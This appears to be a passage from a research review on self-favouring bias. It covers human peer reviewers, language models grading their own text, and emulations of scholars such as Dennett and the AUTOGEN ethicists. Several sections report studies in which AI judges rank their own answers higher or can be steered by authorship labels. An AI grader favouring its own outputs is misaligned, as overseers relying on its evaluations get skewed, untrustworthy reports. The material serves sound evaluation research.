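Raters were more interested in proposals closer to their own work. For 2,996 of the proposals, Gu and Krenn measured the distance between the two researchers' fields. The correlation between distance and interest was −0.22, which is weak but consistent, and opposite in direction to the grant experiment's result.

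One reason may be that the group leaders were answering a different question. Gu and Krenn treat a rating of interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought or discussion, distinct from its importance, feasibility or novelty, or from willingness to start the project. A specialist could therefore find an idea close to their own work more interesting than an outsider would but give it a lower score for impact, because the specialist cares about the question and can see why the proposed method won't answer it.

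The correlation doesn't prove that people prefer ideas for being close to their own. A project that joins two distant fields may be forced, and anyone might find it less interesting. Gu and Krenn acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without also having researchers outside the proposed collaboration rate the ideas. Measuring the self-favouring gap requires the same comparison with other judges.

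In a small follow-up, six group leaders in physics rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Ideas by PhD students averaged 2.47 and ideas by a newer model, GPT-5.2, averaged 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had only ten minutes for each idea and no internet access. Both sets of ideas drew on the rater's own papers, so neither had an obvious advantage from resembling the rater's work. That is rarely true when an emulation is compared with a stranger.

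### Sharing a topic and sharing an opinion

| Study | What made the work close | Did reviewers know whose work it was? | How they treated close work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | The reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Funded it more often than its quality justified |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | The paper cited the reviewer | No | Scored it slightly higher |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar medical keywords | No | Scored it lower for impact |
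| Gallo and colleagues | The reviewer felt expert in the topic | Yes | Scored it lower for merit |
| Gu and Krenn | The proposed partner was in a nearby field | They knew an AI system wrote it | Found it more interesting |

Whether reviewers knew the names doesn't explain the disagreement, since reviewers showed both favour and severity with and without them. Panel discussion probably doesn't explain it either. Li's panels discussed the applications, while the other grant reviewers worked alone. But in two experiments with 369 evaluators, Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If discussion has the same effect, it should have made Li's panels more severe.

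The way closeness was measured is a better explanation. Two people who study the same hormone will share most of their keywords but may hold opposite theories about what it does. Sharing a topic gives a reviewer the knowledge to find faults but no reason to be kind. But a reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful, so Li's measure reflects approval as well as a shared topic.

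Reviewers' sympathy for a work probably depends more on whether they agree with it than on whether they share its topic. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), which reviews the evidence on bias in peer review, cites research from 1977 for the claim that reviewers may be more critical of work that challenges their beliefs. It adds that a researcher from a competing school of thought may see no value in a study. This fits the earlier finding that people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. But none of the studies in the table recorded whether the reviewer agreed with the work, so they provide little direct evidence about agreement, the kind of resemblance that an emulation has most of.

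Knowledge and sympathy can also affect the same grade. Li found both in the same panels, and the resemblance effect in the model of the grade is really the difference between them:

*resemblance effect = marks added by sympathy − marks lost to faults that only a close reader finds*

Closeness raises scores when reviewers' sympathy for the work outweighs the faults they find, as seems to have happened in Munich, and lowers them when the faults outweigh the sympathy, as in the grant competition.

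### An emulation shares everything at once

An emulation shares the original's topic, methods, opinions and style. The severity that comes with a shared topic mostly won't offset the sympathy that comes with the rest, because everybody in the grading test answers the same questions. The stranger's answer is on the original's topic too, so the original reads both answers as a specialist.

A reviewer with that eye doesn't find the same share of the faults in both answers. In another invented example, a stranger and an emulation give equally good answers. Each answer has merits worth 9 points and four faults that take off half a point each, so each deserves a 7. Three of the emulation's faults come from mistaken beliefs that it learned from the original. An outsider notices one fault in each answer. The original notices three of the stranger's faults but only one of the emulation's, and feels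 no sympathy for either author.

| Grader | Stranger's answer | Emulation's answer | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Original | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The original gives lower marks than outsiders on average, just like the specialists in the grant competition, but still favours the emulation by a whole point. If agreeing with the emulation's conclusion adds another half point, the advantage grows to 1.5 points. A test designer who saw only the original's lower marks could easily conclude that there was no favouritism to worry about.

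The same prediction also follows from Li's equation. NIH reviewers judged the quality of work close to their own more accurately than that of other work. But an original may judge an emulation's answers less accurately than a stranger's answers, because the original and the emulation share blind spots. Extra insight would then be negative while bias stayed positive, so the original's knowledge would no longer make up for the favouritism.

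The person being emulated may favour the emulation less than this if most of its errors are new slips, or if small differences from their own view irritate them. They may also know from failed attempts why their usual method won't work on a problem, and so find a fault that nobody else would.

The direction of the bias probably depends on what the original has to judge. A specialist can find plenty of faults in a proof or an experimental design, so severity should be common wherever the original's own beliefs are sound. When the original judges which research direction looks promising, there are fewer definite errors to find and the original's opinions matter more. The emulation should gain most from these judgments, and the group leaders' ratings suggest that it would gain even more if the original were asked how interesting an answer is.

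Several originals in the same field could test this by grading anonymous answers from their own emulation and from one another's. Each emulation would be close to one grader and less close to the rest, like the voices in Munich. The originals should also list the faults they find in each answer. Originals who give their own emulation higher marks are missing errors if they list fewer of the faults that the other graders found, and being lenient if they list the same faults.

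## Language models that grade their own text

Having several researchers grade one another's emulations is slow and expensive, but the same experiment is easy to run with language models. Each model writes answers, then every model grades all of them. Developers already use models as graders to rank AI systems, so researchers have looked closely at whether these graders favour their own text.

Language models are an informative comparison because experimenters can separate the name on a text, who wrote it, and how familiar it is, which usually go together in people. A person tends to remember an answer they spent an afternoon on, but a model given its own text in a new conversation has no record of writing it. An experimenter can therefore put any label on the text, repeat the trial thousands of times, and measure how familiar the text is to the model.

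An original gets tired after grading a few dozen answers, so the people testing an emulation may be tempted to let it grade thousands in the original's place. If language models favour their own text, the emulation's grades could have this bias as well as every blind spot it shares with the original.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each pair, one summary was the model's own and the other was by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries, even when two models were judging each other's work and couldn't both be right about which summary was better.

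The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The team also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference.

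Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with people's, using conversations in which a person had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the others slightly underrated their own answers.

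Wataoka and colleagues suspected that familiarity caused self-preference, and measured it by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word of a text. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the answers were their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for familiar text could look like self-preference even if the model didn't recognise the text as its own. But the team couldn't obtain perplexity figures for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

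### Good writers, lenient judges and biased judges

A model may prefer its own text because it writes well. If every model in a group grades every other model's text as well as its own, the marks can be split into parts:

*mark = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-text premium + remainder*

The writer effect is how highly the judges as a group score a model's text, and the judge effect is how highly a model scores text in general. The *own-text premium* is what a model adds to the score of its own text beyond these two effects, and the rest of the score is noise. Like the self-favouring gap, the premium measures how much models favour their own text, but it covers a whole group of judges at once.

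In this invented example, three models mark one another out of 10:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by X | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Text by Y | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Text by Z | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

On average, X gives its own text 2.1 points more than it gives the others', Y gives its own 0.6 more, and Z gives its own 0.9 less. These gaps don't measure self-preference alone, because all three models rate X's text best and Z's worst. X also gives higher marks in general. The three marks that models gave their own text average 6.6 and the other six average 6.0, a difference of 0.6. I built the table by adding 0.6 points to each model's mark for its own text.

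*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this method to an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. All five favored model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

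The own-text premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company with an interest in the answer, but the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

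If language models share a preference for model-written text, a model's comparison of an emulation with its original may be biased, because the emulation's answer is model-written and the original's usually isn't. The judge could strongly favour the emulation even with no extra preference for its own text. Replacing the judge with an unrelated model wouldn't help if that model shares the preference.

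Judge models can also seem to favour their own answers because they can't identify the correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and checked whether the judge chose the replacement as often. One small model chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' worse answers. Across repetitions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

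That correction may remove too much. If the other model's answer contains the same mistake as the judge's own, the judge may choose that answer because it agrees with it. The subtraction would then remove this agreement as if it were uncertainty, just as comparing an original with its emulation hides most of the original's bias.

### Eight judges that favoured their own answers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families supplied two models each. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them.

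On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.26 when the judges had no list of criteria. In another test, which used simulated consultations instead of single answers, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62.

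Some figures for individual models are easy to misread. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked them second on average, so it could hardly have raised them further. GPT-5.6 Terra marked harshly but still favoured itself. It gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

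Averaged over the eight judges, this measure is the same calculation as the own-text premium, so the arithmetic can't explain why Ansari and colleagues found a large effect and Żatuchin didn't. The newer models may be more biased. The older experiment also had models choose only between model-written and human text, never between their own text and another model's, and a judge that chooses model-written text 95% of the time has little room to show an extra preference for its own.

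Another possible reason is that the texts differed in how much they let a model express an opinion. The product descriptions restated the same facts, while an answer to a medical question contains a judgment about what to do. A judge may rank its own answer first because it agrees with the advice. Żatuchin's analysis of another set of results fits this explanation. Four models had read passages that they or the other models had written to answer factual questions, and the premium for their own passages was 14.8 points. Żatuchin points out that such a passage states what the model that wrote it already believes, so the models could be preferring passages that match their beliefs.

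*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides evidence against this explanation. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. The models' tastes were distinct enough for a simple statistical method to attribute about half of the selections to the right model. But after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks, and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, models rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale. With those two judges included, the simplest analysis found a preference of 0.18 points, and a more flexible one found no reliable preference.

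The judges saw only lists of ready-made sentences, so none of them could favour its own wording. Wording seems to matter in other studies. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper that compared judges' choices with those of other models, found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's review. If that also holds for people, the rewriting suggested earlier for blind grading would remove some of the bias but leave much of it.

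Other results from 2026 are mixed. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* analysed 1.29 million scores that 12 models gave to image captions. It found that models tended to favour their own captions even after the analysis separated preference from quality, and that some related models favoured one another's. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. By Żatuchin's count, eight judges favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Some of the models best at telling good answers from bad ones were strongly biased. Having models compare answers one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

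The most relevant case for an original grading an emulation is a language model grading text by another model in its family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges scored text by models from their own and other families, but never their own text. Żatuchin reports that they favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This is better evidence than the accent experiment that partial resemblance affects grading, because nobody asked the judges how similar the answers were. But related models share training data, methods and style, and we can't tell from this result which of these the judges were responding to.

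### Claiming the better text

Models often decide which text is theirs by judging which is better, which is a problem for the 2024 explanation based on recognition. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, code, conversation and answers to safety-related questions. Models identified their own text almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but often did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one, because they claimed the stronger model's text as their own.

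The team also asked "Which is better?" instead of "Which is yours?" and got very similar answers. Across models, the rate at which they preferred their own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how well they recognised it, depending on the task. People make a similar mistake when they pick a flattering photograph as their real face, but a model needn't have a flattering view of itself to make it, because any model that usually writes better than its rivals can sensibly guess that the better text is its own.

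This rule doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers estimated how well each model would recognise its own text when the other text came from an equally strong model. In the main version of the test, 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly. But they didn't control for text length, which may have helped the models identify some of the texts.

St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to general instructions. After the training most similar to the ranking task, the first model ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and the second ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The third model ranked its own answers lower after most kinds of training. The researchers then trained the first model to claim the second model's text as its own, and it ranked the second model's answers 1.14 places higher. When they trained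 the second model to claim text by a larger model from the first model's family, it ranked that larger model's answers 0.33 places higher.

So a false belief about authorship, or at least training that has the same result, can redirect favouritism towards someone else's text. This could happen by accident in an emulation of a particular person. If its developers train it to treat that person's papers as its own work, it may come to favour that person's answers. None of these studies used such an emulation, so we don't know whether this bias would outweigh the shared preference for model-written text.

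Labels can shift grades without any training. In the experiment with story ingredients, judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was called "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with blind marks, most gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another model's.

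The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which one model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the mark for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the mark for feasibility by 0.12. Who actually wrote a proposal made no difference to its marks, but the researchers had nearly guaranteed this result by choosing pairs of proposals that each judge had marked similarly in blind grading.

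Naming the models had the opposite effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the model that wrote it, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. One reason may be that the labels were product names. A model has to work out that a name like GPT-5.6 Sol refers to itself, which isn't necessary when it is told that an answer is "your own". Hiding the names barely changed the bias.

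### A taste for predictable writing

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant also makes its writing more predictable. If judges prefer text they find easy to predict, this training could make the bias worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of this training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

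Training made the stories more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per word or word fragment in one case, and about 24% less in the other. But the trained judges' preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

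This weakens the idea that training gives judges a growing preference for predictable text, but it doesn't refute Wataoka and colleagues. A judge can have that preference before the training starts, and one of the untrained models did slightly prefer predictable stories. The experiment also couldn't detect self-preference, because no judge was given stories by models from its own family.

It is hard to test fairly whether models are biased toward predictable text, because predictable text may be better. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, but many of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing how each story had been produced, and they thought the more predictable story was better in six. A model that agreed with them wouldn't be showing a bias. Wataoka and colleagues partly avoided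 this problem by comparing models' choices with people's.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect than predictability. When asked which of two stories was "better", every judge reliably preferred a real story to the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably preferred the real story, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Anyone who uses an emulation as a grader should probably include a few ruined answers to check that it responds to the question as intended.

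### Accepting corrections

Another way to look for favouritism is to offer a model a correction to its own text and see whether it rejects the change. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave four mid-range models writing tasks with simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a particular word. A computer program found drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

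Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the models were defending their own work. People, by contrast, became far more willing to abandon their own faulty arguments when those arguments were presented as somebody else's.

The models serving as outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they saw. A lenient author paired with a lenient outsider would look unbiased. Guey and Bougault also say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. In addition, a missing capital letter leaves little room for disagreement. The medical answers gave judges much more, as would a dispute over whether a research direction is promising.

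### What carries over to people

A model has no career that depends on how its answers rank, and no colleagues who might think it conceited. It also has no memory of effort. Even when its draft is still in the conversation, it has only the text. These experiments therefore can't estimate the IKEA effect, or how much a person's pride in their work adds to the grade they give it.

In the medical results, the eight judges favoured their own answers even though the answers were unnamed and the judges had no pride in them or memory of writing them. The cause must have been in the answers and in the standards the judges applied to them. This makes the results more worrying for blind grading, because a person who grades blind also brings the standards they wrote by. Forgetting that they wrote an answer may not make them neutral about it.

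The size of the effect in models doesn't carry over to people. Models learn to write and to judge in the same training, on far more text than anyone could read, and people in the product experiment didn't share their preference for model-written prose. An original might find the emulation's fluency irritating where another model would rate it highly. If the emulation grades in the original's place, agreement between the two on past answers would offer some reassurance only if those answers included both human and machine writing. An emulation could match the original's marks on a hundred human-written papers and still overrate the first machine-written one it graded.

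## Scholars who judged models trained on their own writing

We found no study in which a scholar blindly graded scholarly work by a model trained on their writing, though our search was small and may have missed one. In the nearest cases, someone else did the judging, the scholar knew which text came from the model, or the question was about likeness to the scholar rather than quality.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

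The best-known case is a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who supplied his own works for the project. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers then asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have offended people, but they did not select any answers for quality.

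The most important judges were 25 experts on Dennett's work, nominated by Dennett or Strasser. They knew that one of the five answers to each question was his and that a program trained on his writing had produced the other four. The researchers expected them to pick Dennett's answer at least 80% of the time, but they averaged 5.08 out of ten, or about 51%. Random guessing would average 2 out of ten.

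Two of the ten questions, about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, were easier because Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model never used their first names. The experts got these two questions right 78% of the time and the other eight 44% of the time.

After each guess, the experts rated the same five answers from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Dennett's own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's 2.34. An expert who had just picked a machine answer as Dennett's probably rated it higher as a result, so the ratings are not fully independent of the guesses.

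The experts' knowledge still affected their ratings. One machine answer called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. The experts gave it 1.20, but 98 people recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, gave it 3.59 for sounding like a real philosopher. An outside judge could easily accept an answer that the person being imitated would reject.

Asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, Dennett answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked this answer as his. Eleven picked a model-generated answer that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires. Some test takers said afterwards that Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work. Dennett then told the researchers that he wished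 he had added a sentence, because he does think that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort.

A scholar's answer on a given day is an imperfect record of what they think. A test that treats it as the correct answer can penalise a model for repeating a view that the scholar has published and still holds. But a model trained on a scholar's whole career may also give an opinion that the scholar abandoned long ago.

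Schwitzgebel and colleagues used the difficulty of telling the model's answers from Dennett's as a measure of quality, because the quality of philosophy is hard to measure directly. This measure works only to the extent that Dennett's own answers were good. If he was wrong about free will, a faithful model of him would be wrong too, and the experts would have just as much trouble telling the two apart. The model's answers were also only 37 to 146 words long, too short for much of an argument.

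### What Dennett would sign on to

Dennett said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He added that a few of the best contained something he "would sign on to without further ado".

This is the closest case we found to a scholar grading the scholarly work of a model that emulates him, but it isn't very close. Dennett was talking about answers he knew a machine had written. He gave no marks, and he didn't assess his own answers or a stranger's for comparison, so we can't calculate a self-favouring gap. The answers' resemblance to his own work may have made them seem better to him, but he also called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and thought it could do great damage, which may have made him judge them more harshly.

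A scholar can also agree with an answer and still think it poor. One machine answer on free will, which 11 experts took for Dennett's, called the question huge and complex, said that there are different types of freedom, and gave only the example of not being physically constrained. Dennett held that free will is compatible with determinism, and he could probably have agreed with every sentence. But the question was which kinds of freedom are worth having, and the answer didn't address that. The researchers had cut the machine's answers to about the length of Dennett's, which may explain the omission.

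The opposite case, in which a scholar at first rejects a good answer, matters more for research. If the model had found a serious objection to Dennett's theory of consciousness, he wouldn't have accepted it right away, and perhaps not for months, but it would have been more useful than another paragraph he already agreed with. To do new work, an emulation must produce some answers that the scholar would accept only after an argument, and those answers would fail a test of immediate agreement.

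A model can also produce answers that a scholar agrees with by copying the scholar's own writing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked for this and found only 21 strings of six or more words that appeared in both the model's answers and its training texts, nearly all of them titles or stock phrases. The model used Dennett's favourite turns of phrase somewhat more often than he did, and the researchers suggest that it might be a "supernormal" Dennett.

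Newer models don't always pass this check. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six recent models samples of reviews by 100 Amazon customers and asked for new reviews in the same style. They measured how close the results came with LUAR, the network from the wedding vows experiment. Most models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. The person being imitated might approve a copied paragraph because they wrote it, so testers should check for copying before grading starts.

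Software that measures style can't replace the original writer's opinion, either. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) used the same network to compare machine drafts with individual writers' styles. It warns that a good match doesn't show that the draft is correct or that the writer would endorse it.

### Three ethicists and their models

In the other well-known case, *AUTOGEN* (2023), Mann, Earp and colleagues built the models themselves. They trained versions of GPT-3 on the academic writing of three team members, with one model for each person and a fourth for all three together. The models drafted introductions and other sections of real and hypothetical papers. The team thought many of the drafts were better than the ordinary GPT-3's in format, style, overall quality and novelty of ideas, though the quality also varied more.

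The team's later reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, calls this evaluation informal. The judges had invented the system, and three of them had written its training texts, so they had reasons to like the drafts regardless of their quality. The comparison also doesn't show that training each model on its own judge's papers helped, because the ordinary GPT-3 had no special training in how an ethics paper should look, and training on any good ethicist's papers might have fixed that.

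The team had three scholars and a personal model for each, so it could have run the test suggested earlier without training another model. Each scholar would have graded unlabelled work from their own model and from the other two. The result might have understated the bias, because people who write papers together tend to share opinions.

The original author's judgment also matters more because the drafts vary in quality. A model that writes one excellent draft and four poor ones is more useful than one that writes five mediocre drafts, but only if somebody can pick out the excellent one. An author who picks the draft that sounds most like their own thinking may discard the one with the new idea.

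### The charge that the models copy blind spots

*The American Journal of Bioethics* published commentaries on the AUTOGEN paper. In one, Laacke and Gauckler argued that people's writing reflects their prejudices, blind spots and fallacies as well as their strengths, so a model trained on it may reproduce all of these. Resnik and Hosseini shared this worry and added that the inherited weaknesses may be especially hard to identify in ethics, because they lie in moral frameworks and cultural assumptions rather than plain factual errors.

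The team conceded that this was probably right, but replied that scholars who write without a model also repeat their own blind spots, so the problem isn't unique to machines. They added that language models can help find such weaknesses in any text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The first reply is true, but it leaves out scale. A philosopher might write three papers based on a mistaken premise in a year, and colleagues have time to object. A hundred copies of an emulation could produce three thousand arguments from the same premise in that time, and the plan to run emulations of alignment researchers depends on that kind of speed.

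The second reply is better. A general-purpose model could independently check whatever the original has approved, and current models would do this far better than those of 2023. It would help most where it doesn't already share the original's belief.

The team's main safeguard worries me more. It is *co-creation*, in which the human user checks the facts, edits the draft and takes responsibility for the result. This should catch invented references and muddled sentences. But the user is the person whose beliefs the model copied, and so is badly placed to catch the errors that the commentators had in mind. The earlier calculation about copied beliefs and new errors applies here.

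The reply's last sentence, written by one of the AUTOGEN models, is a small example. It recommends that academics engage in co-creation instead of trying to stop or restrict the technology. The team says it endorses this conclusion, which is to be expected because the paper reaches the same one. The sentence may well be right, but the team's endorsement shows only that the model had learned what the team thinks, much as Dennett's agreement showed only that a model had learned his views.

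The team and its critics also disagreed about whose work the output is. The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be more like a separate co-author, a kind of academic clone, and that its user couldn't take credit for what it wrote. The team was more willing to give the user credit. It cited early results from the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, where people gave somebody more credit for a useful blog post written with a personalised model than for the same post written with a general one. Many of them reasoned that the personalised model drew on the person's past skill and effort. Originals who think this way may feel that an emulation's answer is partly theirs even if they had no hand in it, which could raise their marks for it. Those who agree with Nyholm may mark the same answer as they would a colleague's.

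### Blind readers who were not the author

GPT-3 is now far behind the best models, so neither of these cases shows how well a current model can imitate a scholar. The best recent evidence on training a model on one person's writing comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. They never judged their own passages. Another 516 college-educated readers also judged pairs.

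When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time, and the preference reversed. These are the researchers' estimates of how often each group would choose a passage by the trained model:

| Judges | As closer to the author's style | As better written |
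|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

The trained writers were much more confident that the model had captured the author's style than that it had written the better passage. People testing an emulation should expect a similar difference. If they ask only whether an answer sounds like the original, they may get an impressive result without learning much about whether the answer is good.

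The training also removed most of the signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the passages by models given only instructions and examples, but only 3% of those by the specially trained models. An original who grades blind may therefore be unable to recognize the emulation's answer by its clichés, as people often could a few years ago. That would weaken any prejudice against machine writing, but would also make originals more likely to mistake the emulation's answer for their own.

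The human passages in this experiment were also imitations, so the trained model beat a talented young writer imitating Atwood, not Atwood herself. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes a more striking result, in which creative writing students preferred AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez to the writers' own work, or couldn't tell them apart. In research, an equivalent of the published experiment would compare an emulation of a supervisor with a graduate student trying to answer as that supervisor would. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the emulation could replace the supervisor.

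*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges chose the human passage 82.7% of the time before the special training and the model's passage 62% of the time after it. This shouldn't count as a second confirmation, because the 28 writers and 50 authors appear to be the same as in the earlier study.

The new material comes from interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some decided that the point of writing lay more in the process and the writer's intentions than in the quality of the prose. Such rethinking is reasonable, but if a grader changes criteria partway through a test, the earlier and later marks can't be compared. Testers should therefore withhold the results from the person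 being emulated until every answer has been marked, because someone who learns that the emulation is winning might start to reward whatever it seems to lack.

### People who rated their own twins

Some recent studies of personal AI systems, though not of scholarship, had people judge models of themselves. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CogniPair*, built "digital twins" of people from personality profiles and put the twins through simulated speed dates and job interviews. Twenty people watched recordings of their own twin on dates, and another ten watched theirs being interviewed. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated how faithfully the twin behaved at 5.6 on average, and the second at 5.8. They agreed with the twin's choices 74% and 81% of the time, respectively.

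These ratings are hard to interpret, because the participants knew they were watching their own twin, and Ye and colleagues describe no comparison with anyone else's. Most people on a first date are polite, ask questions and laugh at jokes, so a stranger's twin might also have seemed quite faithful. One control would be to show some people a stranger's twin and tell them it is their own. If they also rated it 5.6, the rating would reflect the label, or how alike people are on dates, rather than the quality of the twin.

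The agreement figures also need a baseline. If two people each say yes to 85% of their dates independently, they will make the same decision nearly 75% of the time. The survey twins discussed earlier matched their originals only weakly. They were built differently and did different things, but the contrast is a reason to check whether a twin behaves like its original, as well as asking whether the original recognises it.

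The participants may also have felt that they had helped make their twins. Ye and colleagues infer people's personalities from a game in which players choose what to do in about a dozen imaginary situations, such as meeting two hikers who are arguing over a map. That isn't much work, but a little work was enough to affect the children with the foam monsters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a study in which 432 people rated their own AI creations more highly, particularly when money was at stake.

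People who prefer text that resembles their own writing aren't always biased. For *Panza* (2024), a system that drafts emails in its user's style, six people trained models on their own data and rated how useful the drafts were. Two versions of the personalised model averaged 2.56 and 2.65, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary model that could look up relevant text. If I want a machine to answer my email, a draft that sounds like me is better, and I am the right person to judge that. But resemblance can mislead me when the text has a purpose beyond pleasing me, since a proof that sounds like me is no more likely to be valid.

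In the most recent test, the judges were people who knew the person being imitated, rather than that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, invented the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two unnamed players and decides which is a particular person the judge knows. They discussed problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers used ten years of one team member's messages to build a system to imitate that person, and 20 of the person's friends and colleagues took part.

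In 20 rounds, the real person played against the system, and the judges picked the person 13 times. In another 10 rounds, the system played against a friend who was also imitating the person, and the judges picked the system 7 times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. With so few rounds, the judges' true success rate against the system could be from about 43% to 82%, so the experiment doesn't show whether friends can usually spot the imitation.

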